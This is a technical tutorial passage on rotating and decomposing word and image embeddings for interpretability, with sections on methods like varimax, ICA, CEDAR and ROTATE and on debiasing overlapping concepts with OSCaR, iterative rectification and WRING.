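To measure whether the new coordinates made sense, they used the word intrusion test. It takes the five words with the highest values on a coordinate and adds an intruder, a word that ranks in the lower half on that coordinate but in the top 10% on another. If the five words are *daughter*, *wife*, *sister*, *mother* and *son*, the intruder *bigram* is easy to spot.

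Asking people about 300 coordinates in every embedding would have taken too long, so Park and colleagues used a distance ratio. They measured the distance between two words as 1 minus their cosine. For each coordinate, they divided the average distance between the intruder and the five words by the average distance among the five words. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is no further from the five words than they are from each other. The table gives averages over all coordinates.

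| Rotation | Skip-gram, orthogonal | Skip-gram, oblique | GloVe, orthogonal | GloVe, oblique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.258 | – | 1.095 | – |
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.385 | 1.248 | 1.225 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.398 | 1.289 | 1.222 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.386 | 1.261 | 1.174 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.145 | 1.102 | 1.081 |

The best orthogonal rotation was parsimax for skip-gram (1.596) and varimax for GloVe (1.289). Orthogonal rotations don't change the cosine between any two word vectors, so the gain comes entirely from a change in which words rank highest on each coordinate.

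The word lists show the same improvement. Before rotation, the top words on one randomly chosen skip-gram coordinate were *householder*, *asked*, *indicted*, *there* and *ethnic*. After the parsimax rotation, one coordinate had *twitter*, *facebook*, *youtube*, *myspace* and *internet*, and another had *paintings*, *portraits*, *painting*, *drawings* and *painter*. Some coordinates were grammatical, such as one with *that*, *which*, *when*, *where* and *but*.

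Unlike the ends of a sentiment direction, the two ends of these axes are rarely opposites. Usually the words at one end form a coherent group, and those at the other end are less coherent. On some axes the two ends hold words that often follow one another, such as *depends* and *rely* at one end and *on* and *upon* at the other. Reading each coordinate from the end with the larger values raised the parsimax ratio for skip-gram from 1.596 to 2.442.

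Scores on word similarity and analogy tests did not change under the orthogonal rotations. For skip-gram, the correlation with human similarity ratings stayed at 0.374, and accuracy stayed at 66.8% on analogies about meaning and 65.2% on analogies about grammar. The tests use only cosines, which orthogonal rotations preserve, so the unchanged scores are not evidence that the new axes are good.

Oblique rotations, which do not keep the axes at right angles, gave mixed results. Oblique varimax raised the correlation with similarity ratings to 0.422 and slightly raised accuracy on meaning analogies to 67.3%, but it lowered accuracy on grammar analogies to 62.4%. Every oblique rotation gave lower distance ratios than the matching orthogonal rotation.

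### When the rotation has a definite answer

A program that minimises f always returns a rotation, even when the data don't favour one. If the word vectors form a round Gaussian cloud, in which every coordinate independently follows the same bell curve, the cloud looks the same from every side, so no set of axes is better than another. If the cloud is stretched, PCA can find its long axes, but the directions of greatest variance may not match concepts.

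A departure from the bell curve can determine the axes. One measure of this departure is kurtosis, which for a coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of its fourth power. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, so excess kurtosis is defined as the kurtosis minus 3.

Take two independent concepts s₁ and s₂ with excess kurtosis e₁ and e₂. A rotation mixes them into the coordinates as₁ + bs₂ and −bs₁ + as₂, where a² + b² = 1. The excess kurtosis of the two mixtures adds up to

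(a⁴ + b⁴)(e₁ + e₂) = (1 − 2a²b²)(e₁ + e₂).

If e₁ + e₂ is positive, the total excess kurtosis is largest when a or b is zero, meaning each axis lines up with one concept. At 45 degrees, the total is half that maximum. If both concepts are normally distributed, the total is zero at every angle, so kurtosis cannot locate the axes.

Concepts that matter for only a few words have high kurtosis. A concept with the value 10 for 0.5% of words, −10 for another 0.5%, and 0 for the rest has a variance of 1 and a kurtosis of 100. A concept with the value 1 for half the vocabulary and −1 for the other half also has a variance of 1, but its kurtosis is only 1, so varimax would tend to turn the axes away from it. The method therefore seems better suited to finding narrow topics than scales on which most words have a place.

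*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of models, PCA followed by varimax recovers the underlying factors if their kurtosis is above 3. Sparse factors meet this condition, and researchers can check it in the data. Before this proof, statisticians had generally held that rotating factors could not count as statistical inference.

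Varimax needs more data when the factors' distributions are closer to a bell curve. Han and Zhang (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, showed that for k factors with a small excess kurtosis e, n samples are enough if n is on the order of the larger of k log(n)/e² and k² log²(n)/e. Halving e can therefore quadruple the sample size their result requires.

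Even with plenty of data, the recovered axes can be slightly wrong. In *Beyond Vintage Rotation*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) show that for varimax and many other smooth criteria, the true sparse table is often not the exact optimum. This bias can be as large as the sampling error, and no one can estimate it from the data. Varimax was still fairly accurate in their simulation, so the bias matters less for naming an axis from its top words than for computing a confidence interval for a single coordinate. They propose a criterion with a sharp point at zero that removes the bias for many sparse tables.

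### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for non-Gaussian directions more directly. It first subtracts the mean vector and whitens the result, which means transforming it linearly so that all coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Whitening changes distances, so it is not a rotation. The whitened vectors have the same variance in every direction, so ICA must use other properties of their distribution to choose the axes. It rotates the vectors to make each coordinate as far from Gaussian as possible, because mixtures of independent quantities tend to be closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves.

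*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) compared four rotations of the same whitened 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. The distance ratio in the word intrusion test was 1.04 for whitening along the original axes, 1.13 for principal components, 1.26 for varimax and 1.57 for ICA. These figures can't be compared with the 2017 ones because the corpus and distance measure were different.

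Quartimax, parsimax and factor parsimony also scored 1.26. Whitening gives every coordinate the same Sⱼ, so the penalty in the Crawford-Ferguson criterion is constant and κ has almost no effect. ICA may have done better than varimax because it used a function that grows more slowly than the fourth power, so a few extreme words have less influence.

On the ICA axes, a few coordinates describe a word fairly well. *Ferrari* has high values on axes for cars and for Italian things, and *sushi* on axes for dishes and for Japanese things. When Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the ten largest coordinates of each word, the correct answer to an analogy was among the top ten candidates 37% of the time with ICA, 18% with varimax and 13% with principal components. With all 300 coordinates, it was 54% for every method.

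Whitening itself lowered the score, which was 62% for the unwhitened vectors. Applying the ICA rotation to the principal components without rescaling them avoided this drop, and this method scored 41% with ten coordinates.

Yamagiwa and colleagues also ran ICA separately on fastText embeddings of seven languages. All the axes had positive excess kurtosis, with a median of 30 for English and 12 for Chinese, so the embeddings are far from Gaussian. After matching the axes using translation pairs, they found similar ones in every language, including axes for first names, plants, and ships and the sea.

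Many of the axes they describe as nearly universal probably have only a rough counterpart in another language. In a translation test for five European languages, matched ICA axes led to the right translation of an English word 19% of the time, compared with less than 1% for principal components and 85% for a rotation learned from translation pairs. When they distorted every embedding with a random rotation and random stretching, the accuracy of the ICA axes stayed at 19%, while that of the learned rotation fell from 85% to 19%.

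### Testing for preferred directions

In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) developed a test for whether a set of vectors has any preferred directions and applied it to CLIP, a model that maps images and captions into the same vector space.

The test first removes differences in variance between directions, because a stretched cloud of vectors would otherwise look structured even if it were Gaussian. It then computes the average absolute excess kurtosis across the coordinates and the maximum of the varimax objective over all rotations. To estimate what these values would be without structure, the test applies a different random rotation to each vector and computes them again. This preserves each vector's length but destroys any direction that the vectors share. Applying the same rotation to every vector would leave the structure intact.

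For photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, both numbers were far outside the range that the random rotations produced. Both were within that range for images of pure noise (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81) and for vectors of pure noise (0.55 and 0.60). CLIP's vectors for real images therefore have preferred directions, and this structure does not come from the model alone.

Passing the test does not show that those directions mean anything to a person. Zhao and colleagues note that structured noise also has preferred directions and can pass it. To check whether the directions are useful, they rotated CLIP vectors with varimax to get 50 concepts and used text descriptions to pick out the ones that represent misleading backgrounds. Deleting these concepts raised accuracy on the hardest group of bird photographs from 38.1% to 60.7%. On a collection of celebrity faces, the same procedure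 raised accuracy on the hardest group only from 74.2% to 75.1%.

### From single axes to subspaces

Some concepts need more than one axis. For example, a language model keeps a vector for each position in a text and updates it layer by layer, and this vector may record the previous word. There are thousands of possible previous words, but each position has only one. The model can represent them all in a few dimensions, using directions that are not at right angles, because it never has to represent two of them at once.

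Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for such subspaces with neighbor distance minimization. For example, one concept might have three possible values, represented by arrows in the horizontal plane, and another might have two, represented by arrows along the vertical axis. Each data point is the sum of one arrow from each concept. The points lie on three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, so most have a close neighbour. Their neighbours are further away in a projection onto a vertical plane, because the points spread over the whole plane.

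The method learns an orthogonal matrix R and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. For every data point and every block, it finds the nearest other point within that block. It then adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σ_s Σₙ dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾),

where N is the number of data points, ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of the rotated point n in block s, and n* is its nearest neighbour there.

The method also learns the number and sizes of the blocks from the data. Training starts with small blocks of equal size. At intervals, the program estimates the mutual information between blocks, which measures how much one block reveals about another. It merges any two blocks whose mutual information is above a threshold, then continues to train R. This is roughly what ICA does, except that ICA looks for single coordinates that are as independent as possible, and this method looks for whole blocks.

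Huang and Hahn tested the result on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, in five cases where earlier research had shown what information the model uses. In each case they replaced one block of the vector with the same block from a different text, such as one with a different previous word, and measured how much the model's output changed. If the information is in a single block, only replacing that block should have a large effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 when one block has nearly all of it.

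The learned blocks averaged 0.71. The original axes and a random rotation each averaged 0.21, two orderings of the principal components averaged 0.32 and 0.38, and a method that clusters the features of a sparse autoencoder averaged 0.56. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The 0.71 may be somewhat too high because Huang and Hahn report the settings that did best on these tests.

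Huang and Hahn also tried the method on two larger models from 2024. In one experiment, they gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then had it complete the same sentence. With prompts like this, the model repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. When they replaced one block of 256 of the model's 1,536 dimensions with values from a text about an invented person, the model repeated the false answer every time. That block therefore seems to carry the model's existing information about a person. A separate block of 64 dimensions affected only how the model used the statement in the prompt. Some of the smaller blocks in GPT-2 had no clear interpretation.

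### CEDAR

CEDAR, which Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, rotates the image vectors of a trained model such as CLIP without changing the model. It looks for axes on which a few coordinates are enough to rebuild each vector. The program subtracts the mean vector b, applies an orthogonal matrix U, keeps the k largest coordinates regardless of sign and sets the rest to zero. It then rotates back and measures the error,

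|z − (UᵀΠₖ(U(z − b)) + b)|₁,

where z is the original vector, Πₖ keeps the k largest coordinates and |·|₁ adds up the absolute values. Training begins with all coordinates, gradually reduces k to 10 and then varies k at random between 1 and 19.

Kubaty and colleagues compared CEDAR with four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each with a dictionary of 6,144 entries, on 768-dimensional CLIP vectors. When every method was allowed to lose 25% of the variance, CEDAR needed an average of 11.5 coordinates per image, and the best autoencoder needed 4.2 dictionary entries. At a 35% loss, the figures were 2.7 and 1.6. CEDAR came second at losses of 30% and 35% on a measure that also accounts for the number of coordinates to choose from.

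Kubaty and colleagues conclude from these results that embeddings look entangled mainly because of their axes, not because they have too few dimensions. The results only partly support this, because the best autoencoder was more compact at every level of error. A rotation has only 768 axes, and CLIP may well represent more concepts than that.

CEDAR names each axis after the word whose CLIP vector has the highest cosine with it. For example, the images with the highest values on the axis named "lure" show anglers and freshly caught fish. In two small studies with 23 and 22 people, participants preferred CEDAR's words for an image to those from one of the autoencoders and judged more of CEDAR's words relevant. In a third study, 21 people rated captions that a language model wrote from the reduced image vectors. They rated these captions nearly as highly as captions from the full vectors, while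 most captions from vectors reduced along their original axes did not describe the image.

### ROTATE

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, use a similar approach, called ROTATE, to break up the weights of a single neuron, a unit in a language model that responds to certain inputs and pushes the output towards certain words. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector w by the model's output matrix gives one score for every token, a word or piece of a word. In neurons that earlier research had linked to one clear concept, a few tokens had extreme scores and the rest were near the average, so the scores had high kurtosis. The typical neuron of this kind had higher kurtosis than 90% to 95% of randomly chosen neurons.

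ROTATE therefore turns w into a vector v whose token scores z have high kurtosis, while keeping v close to w. It minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v),

where λ sets the balance. Rotating a single vector can turn it into any other vector of the same length, so the cosine term is what ties v to the neuron. Once the program has found one such vector, called a vocabulary channel, it hides the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times in all. The method needs no text, only the model's weights.

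Avrahamy and colleagues tested ROTATE on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it, two language models from 2024. A language model described each channel, then wrote texts that fit the description and texts that did not. The neuron responded significantly more strongly to the fitting texts for 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer. The figures were 33% to 49% for sparse autoencoder features and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

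Deleting a channel from a neuron's output weights made that channel's tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in text decoded from those weights. Deleting a different channel of the same neuron made them 14% to 24% more frequent on average, though the results varied widely.

### Checking the axes

A rotation method needs a comparison with the unrotated vectors and with a random rotation. The top words on any axis, even a random one, tend to have something in common because they all extend far in the same direction. Park and colleagues compared their results with the original axes and with two sparse, 3,000-dimensional versions of the vectors, but not with a random rotation, so they did not measure how high a distance ratio random axes would reach. Huang and Hahn tested both the original axes and a random rotation, and the two had the same average score.

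The axes should also stay the same when the search starts from a different random point. A researcher can check this by running the search several times, matching the most highly correlated axes across runs regardless of order and sign, and keeping only those that recur. Avrahamy and colleagues report that ROTATE found the same channels from different starting points. Stopping the search too early can also affect the results. In Yamagiwa and colleagues' work, the distance ratio rose from 1.42 after 100 iterations of ICA to 1.55 after 10,000. Retraining the embedding is a stricter test, because a search may find the same axis every time even if that axis is a quirk of one training run.

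Finally, people should check the names. The distance ratio scores the top words using the same vectors that produced them, so it can miss problems that a reader would notice. Automatic naming gives even a meaningless axis a name, because every axis has a nearest word. One safeguard is to name an axis from half of its top words, then ask someone else to use the name to pick the other half out of a mixed list.

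## Separating concepts that overlap

Two concepts in a word embedding often overlap, meaning that their directions are not at right angles. A rotation cannot separate such concepts, because it leaves every angle unchanged.

A rotation can give two concepts separate axes only if their directions are already perpendicular, because rotation preserves dot products. Suppose the directions are u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 and are about 53 degrees apart. Their dot product is 0.6, so (Qu)·(Qv) is also 0.6 for any rotation Q. If Q turns u onto the first axis, the first coordinate of Qv must be 0.6, whatever Q does to the other axes.

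The overlap matters most when a researcher deletes one of the concepts. If u is (1, 0) and v is (0.6, 0.8), deleting u changes v to (0, 0.8), which removes 36% of v's squared length. In general, the fraction removed is the square of the cosine between the two directions, so it is 1% for a cosine of 0.1, 9% for 0.3 and 67% for 0.82.

Densifier assumes that its concepts do not overlap, and Rothe and colleagues note that this may not hold for concepts other than sentiment, concreteness and word frequency. When concepts do overlap, the step that makes the matrix orthogonal again moves the axes away from the concepts. For example, the orthogonal matrix closest to one with rows u and v has rows (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95). Each axis is 18 degrees away from its concept, and each concept has 10% of its squared length on the other concept's axis.

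DensRay finds one concept at a time. Dufter and Schütze note that it must be applied repeatedly to put several concepts into one rotation, so the result depends on which concept comes first.

### Shared, slanted and ordered axes

The simplest option is to accept the overlap, keep both directions, and give each word x two scores, u·x and v·x. The word vectors don't change, and each score is as accurate as it was separately. This is enough for ranking words, but deleting u still removes 36% of v.

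Another option is to use oblique axes, which run along u and v themselves. Every vector x = (x₁, x₂) in the plane of the two concepts can be written as au + bv, with

a = x₁ − 0.75x₂ and b = 1.25x₂.

In these coordinates, u is (1, 0) and v is (0, 1). Setting a to zero is an oblique projection that deletes u and leaves v unchanged. However, v still has a dot product of 0.6 with u, so words with a component along v still get a nonzero score on u.

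Oblique coordinates also distort distances. If a program treats a and b as ordinary coordinates, it computes a cosine of 0 between u and v instead of 0.6. Oblique coordinates amplify errors too, because the formula for b multiplies x₂, and any noise in it, by 1.25. This factor is 1 divided by the sine of the angle between the concepts. It rises to 1.75 for a cosine of 0.82 and to 3.2 for a cosine of 0.95, so oblique axes work poorly for nearly parallel concepts. Dufter and Schütze mention two methods that produce non-orthogonal axes, including a relative of DensRay called oriented PCA, but they chose rotations to preserve the original distances.

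A third option is to put the concepts in order. The first concept gets its full direction, and the next gets whatever is left at right angles to it:

v − (u·v)u = (0.6, 0.8) − 0.6(1, 0) = (0, 0.8).

Scaling this to length 1 gives the second axis, (0, 1). This procedure is called Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation. The result is an ordinary rotation, but it assigns the part that u and v share entirely to u's axis, so v has only 64% of its squared length on its own axis. If v comes first, the axes are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and u has the 64% instead.

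The order of the concepts should therefore depend on the purpose of the analysis. To measure the sentiment of words apart from their formality, for example, a researcher would put formality first and read sentiment from the second axis.

### Bending the space with OSCaR

Researchers can also move the words until the two directions are perpendicular. This cannot be a rotation, so some distances between words must change.

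One way is to apply a single matrix A to the whole vocabulary. *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (2019) describes such a method, soft debiasing, which minimises

‖(AW)ᵀ(AW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(AN)ᵀ(AB)‖².

Here the columns of W are all the word vectors, those of N are the vectors of words that should be neutral, and those of B span the subspace of the unwanted concept. ‖·‖² denotes the sum of the squared entries. The first term penalises changes in the dot products between words, and the second penalises overlap between the neutral words and the concept. If λ is 0, any rotation is a perfect solution. Higher values of λ reduce the overlap but distort the distances more.

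Dev, Li and colleagues (2020), in *OSCaR*, turn each word by a different amount instead. The name stands for Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification. Given two concept directions v₁ and v₂ of length 1, the method keeps v₁ fixed and turns v₂ until it is perpendicular to v₁:

1. Rotate the whole embedding so that the plane containing v₁ and v₂ takes up the first two coordinates. The other d − 2 coordinates will not change.
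2. Measure the angle α between v₁ and v₂. The direction v₂ has to turn by 90° − α.
3. For each word, take the part in the plane and measure its angle φ from v₁. If it lies between v₁ and v₂, turn it by (90° − α)φ/α. If it lies between v₂ and the opposite of v₁, turn it by (90° − α)(180° − φ)/(180° − α). Treat the other half of the plane in the same way, so that opposite vectors turn by the same angle.
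4. Reattach the other coordinates and undo the rotation from the first step.

With v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the angles change as follows.

| Direction of the word in the plane | Angle before | Turn | Angle after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along v₁ | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Halfway between v₁ and v₂ | 26.6° | 18.4° | 45° |
| Along v₂ | 53.1° | 36.9° | 90° |
| Perpendicular to v₁ | 90° | 26.2° | 116.2° |
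| Opposite v₁ | 180° | 0° | 180° |

This graded step turns every word and keeps its length, but it is not a rotation of the space because it changes the angles between vectors. It increases the angle between v₁ and v₂ from 53.1° to 90° and reduces the angle between v₂ and the vector perpendicular to v₁ from 36.9° to 26.2°. Unlike a projection, it can be undone, because it sends no two directions in the plane to the same angle.

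Dev and colleagues tested the method on GloVe vectors, using a direction for occupations as v₁ and the difference between *he* and *she* as v₂. They wanted to weaken the link between gender and occupation without losing the meaning of words such as *matriarch*. To check this, they trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the original vectors, the model gave a 97% probability that a sentence about a woman follows from the same sentence about a matriarch. After an orthogonal projection deleted the gender direction, the probability fell to 16%.

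The table compares OSCaR with one such projection and with iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction that classifier uses. The first column gives the WEAT score for gender and occupation. The next gives the share of neutral sentence pairs, such as one with *doctor* and *woman*, that the model classified correctly. The last gives the share of valid inferences, such as from *lady* to *woman*, that it identified.

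| Method | WEAT | Neutral pairs correct | Valid inferences correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 1.768 | 29.6% | 96.7% |
| One projection | 0.618 | 39.7% | 86.5% |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.495 | 53.9% | 79.3% |
| OSCaR | 0.235 | 41.4% | 91.1% |

OSCaR had the lowest WEAT score and kept the most valid inferences. Iterative nullspace projection did much better on the neutral pairs, though Dev and colleagues point out that its word list overlapped with the test words, which may have given it an advantage. On RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, OSCaR did best on neutral pairs, with 58.8% compared with 32.1% for the original model and 44.0% for iterative nullspace projection.

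### Iterative subspace rectification

Rathore and colleagues say that OSCaR makes the two concepts orthogonal as a whole, though some associations between individual words remain. But Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization*, found that the two concepts' directions are often not orthogonal when recomputed from the moved words.

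OSCaR turns words around the origin, while a concept direction is usually a difference between words. If all the words for both concepts lie far from the origin on the same side, they have similar angles, so OSCaR turns them by similar amounts. The group then rotates almost rigidly, so the angle between the two difference vectors hardly changes.

Iterative subspace rectification corrects this by moving the centre of the turn. It starts from four word lists, such as male words, female words, pleasant words and unpleasant words. Each round has five steps:

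1. Compute the mean vector of each list. The difference between the male and female means is v₁, and the difference between the pleasant and unpleasant means is v₂.
2. Centre the embedding by subtracting the average of the four means from every word.
3. Project each word onto the plane of v₁ and v₂, setting the rest of its vector aside.
4. Turn the part in the plane by OSCaR's graded amount.
5. Restore the rest of the vector and add the average back.

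The next round computes the means again from the moved words. Aboagye and colleagues used ten rounds but found that two to four were usually enough. Once the two directions are perpendicular, an ordinary rotation can place each on its own coordinate axis. This rotation preserves all distances, but the graded steps before it do not.

#### Results on familiar and new words

Aboagye and colleagues tested the method on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. In the first test, they measured WEAT for gender and pleasantness on the same words they had used to compute the directions. In the second, they randomly split longer word lists for gender and for career versus family, applied each method using one half, and measured WEAT on the other half. The second column gives averages over ten splits.

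| Method | Gender and pleasantness, same words | Gender and career, held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.610 | 0.908 |
| One projection | 0.825 | 0.611 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0.475 | 0.184 |
| OSCaR | 0.385 | 0.540 |
| OSCaR repeated ten times | 0.254 | 0.366 |
| Iterative subspace rectification | 0.026 | 0.373 |

Rectification almost eliminated the measured association on the words used to fit it, but removed only about 60% of it on held-out words. When Aboagye and colleagues used the full gender and career lists for both fitting and testing, the score fell to 0.012. Much of that success seems to come from fitting those particular words. In the held-out test, rectification had the lowest score for only one of the eight concept pairs. Results also varied a good deal between splits, with a standard deviation of about 0.25 for gender and career under both rectification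 and iterative nullspace projection.

Aboagye and colleagues attribute part of the gap to some words being irreplaceable in defining a concept. Two random halves of a list may therefore define slightly different concepts. This would make the test noisy, but a useful method still has to work on words outside its lists.

Rectification preserves the concepts themselves better than iterative nullspace projection does. Aboagye and colleagues measured this by splitting the male and female lists into random halves and calculating how strongly the halves of each list still belonged together. The score was 1.767 for the original vectors, 1.768 after rectification with pleasantness and 0.553 after iterative nullspace projection. So the projection's lower score on held-out words came with a large loss of gender information.

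The method can even make gender more prominent. The average size of the dot product between the 50,000 most frequent words and the *he*–*she* direction rose from 0.044 to 0.073. Aboagye and colleagues do not count this as a failure, because words such as *grandma* should keep their gender. But the average covers all 50,000 words, so it does not show whether the increase was limited to such words.

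#### What the dot product can show

Aboagye and colleagues also report the dot product of v₁ and v₂, which measures how close the concepts are to perpendicular. For gender and pleasantness, it fell from 0.029 to 0.000 in three rounds, but it started close to zero. If both vectors have length 1, a dot product of 0.029 corresponds to an angle of 88 degrees. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.06, positive or negative, so gender and pleasantness would already have been closer to perpendicular than most random pairs.

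Unlike the cosine, the raw dot product also depends on the lengths of the vectors. If v₁ and v₂ each had a length of 0.3, the same dot product of 0.029 would mean an angle of 71 degrees.

A dot product near zero can still go with a WEAT score of 0.610 because WEAT uses a different scale. Let m_A, m_B, m_X and m_Y be the means of the four lists. If all word vectors have length 1, the average difference in cosine that WEAT measures is exactly

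(m_X − m_Y)·(m_A − m_B),

which is the dot product of the two concept directions before any rescaling. WEAT then divides it by the standard deviation of the individual words' associations. A small difference can therefore produce a high score if the words vary little.

This relationship also makes the result on familiar words less surprising. Rectification reduces the dot product of the mean differences to zero, which nearly forces the WEAT score to zero on the same word lists.

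The dot product is a poor guide to WEAT scores on other words. In the held-out test for gender and career, it ended at 0.0006 with rectification and 0.671 with repeated OSCaR, but the WEAT scores were almost the same, at 0.373 and 0.366. Whether perpendicular concepts are also independent is a separate question.

#### Three concepts and heavy overlap

For three concepts, the method applies the graded turn in a set order. Each round first separates the two concepts with the smallest dot product. It then projects the third concept's direction onto the plane of the first two and turns the third concept away from that projection. Every round must include all three concepts, because separating one pair completely before starting on the next does not give the intended result.

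Aboagye and colleagues tried this with gendered words, pleasant and unpleasant words, and common first names from the United States and Mexico. Over five rounds, the WEAT score between names and pleasantness fell from 1.151 to 0.142, and each concept kept nearly all of its internal distinction.

The method did more damage when male and female first names replaced the national names. Ten rounds reduced the dot product between the directions for gendered words and gendered names from 0.824 to 0.001. But the coherence score for male and female words fell from 1.767 to 1.103, and the score for the names fell from 1.904 to 1.592. Separating the two concepts damages both because both are largely about gender.

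### WRING

Separating or deleting listed concepts can also affect unlisted ones. *Solving the “Whac-a-mole dilemma”*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, gives the example of a search for pictures of clinical staff, where removing a racial bias could strengthen a gender bias.

Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *WRING Out the Bias*, trace this effect to the fact that projection shortens vectors. Projection removes the part of a vector x that lies in the subspace of the listed concept and keeps the rest, x_⊥. Dot products with directions perpendicular to the subspace stay the same, but cosine divides them by a smaller length, so these cosines are all multiplied by |x|/|x_⊥|. In the opening example, deleting u shortens v from 1 to 0.8, so any existing bias along a perpendicular direction becomes 25% larger.

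Their alternative, Weighted Rotational Debiasing (WRING), keeps the length. They designed it for vision-language models such as CLIP, where a text query retrieves the images whose vectors have the highest cosine with it. The listed concept might be the background of a photograph, with the groups *indoors* and *outdoors*. WRING changes the query vector in four steps:

1. Find one vector of length 1 for each group, for example the rescaled average of its image vectors, and make these vectors the columns of a matrix C.
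2. Find the unit vector w in the subspace of these columns that has the same cosine with every group.
3. Split the query vector into x_C and x_⊥.
4. Replace x_C with a vector of the same length along w, giving x′ = x_⊥ + |x_C|w.

The vector w must lie in the subspace, so w = Ca for some list of weights a. It must also have equal dot products with the groups, so Cᵀw = CᵀCa must be a multiple of **1**, the vector of all ones. Solving for a gives w proportional to C(CᵀC)⁻¹**1**.

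For example, let the group vectors be (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and let the query be (0.6, 0, 0.8). The query's cosines with the groups are 0.6 and 0.36, so it is closer to the first. The vector w is (0.89, 0.45, 0), and the new query is (0.54, 0.27, 0.8), whose cosine with both groups is 0.54. Its cosine with the third axis, which might represent another concept, stays at 0.8, whereas projection would have raised it to 1.

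WRING sends the part x_C of every vector to the same direction w, so despite its name it does not apply one rotation to the whole space. The query (0, 0.6, 0.8) also becomes (0.54, 0.27, 0.8), so the change cannot be undone, and information about which group a vector was closer to is lost.

WRING fully protects other concepts only if they are perpendicular to the listed one. It changes the vector by |x_C|w − x_C, which lies in the listed concept's subspace. A concept that overlaps with this subspace can therefore gain or lose bias, depending on its direction.

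#### Tests on images

Gerych and colleagues compared WRING with projection on three CLIP models and four image collections, two of faces, one of dogs and one of clothing. They removed one bias, such as gender, and measured how much another, such as race, changed in the retrieved images. WRING changed the other bias much less than projection did, and its effects were more consistent. Both methods reduced the target bias more when the group vectors came from images than from text.

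In three of the collections, however, the highest average cosine between the directions of different concepts was below 0.03. For the clothing images it was 0.23. The tests therefore mostly covered concepts that hardly overlap, where WRING already has a mathematical advantage.

In another experiment, Gerych and colleagues removed gender from CLIP's classification of hair colour in photographs of celebrities. They then divided people by gender and by three attributes they had not listed, and measured the accuracy for the worst-off group.

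| Method | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Nose shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 72.8% | 87.4% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| Projection | 78.9% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| WRING | 80.6% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

WRING did better than projection on gender, age and nose shape, but by less than two percentage points on each. On skin tone it did slightly worse, and the accuracy gap between groups rose from 5.3 points to 8.9 with WRING and to 6.4 with projection. WRING therefore reduces side effects in most of these cases but does not prevent them.

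### Choosing between the options

A good first step is to compute the cosine between the two directions from several different word lists. If it stays below about 0.1, an ordered rotation is usually the best choice, because the second concept loses at most 1% of its squared length and all distances stay the same. An ordered rotation also suits stronger overlaps when one concept clearly has priority.

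Oblique axes work better when both concepts matter equally and the aim is to describe a word by how much of each it contains. They require accurate estimates of both directions, because an error in one also changes the coordinate for the other. Researchers can keep the original vectors for measuring similarity.

Bending makes sense when other software will use the vectors and the association is unwanted, such as the one between gender and occupation. The main risk is that it also separates concepts that belong together. Dev and colleagues give the example of *pregnant*, whose association with *female* and *mother* is part of its meaning. Before bending an embedding, a researcher should list the associations that must be kept, and afterwards test them on words that weren't used to compute the directions.

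## What a right angle between two concepts means

Iterative subspace rectification makes two concept directions perpendicular, but this does not guarantee that the concepts are independent. Suppose the directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the vocabulary has four words at (1, 1), (2, 2), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2). Each word's two concept scores are equal, so either score determines the other. Whether the scores are correlated depends on how the words are spread, which the angle between the directions does not show.

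### Right angles by chance

Random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If u and v are random unit vectors in d dimensions, we can rotate both so that u lies along the first axis. This doesn't change the cosine of the angle between them, which is now the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's coordinates add up to 1, and v is equally likely to point in any direction, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

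In 300 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.058. About 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.113 and 0.113, or an angle between 83.5 and 96.5 degrees. A cosine inside that range is weak evidence of anything. A cosine of 0.3 is more than five standard deviations from zero, which suggests that the two directions have something in common.

This baseline assumes that a direction is equally likely to point anywhere, but directions computed from words favour some axes over others. Let pᵢ be the average share of a vector's squared length that falls on principal axis i. If the vectors have no average direction, the variance of the cosine between two independent ones is

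p₁² + p₂² + … + p_d².

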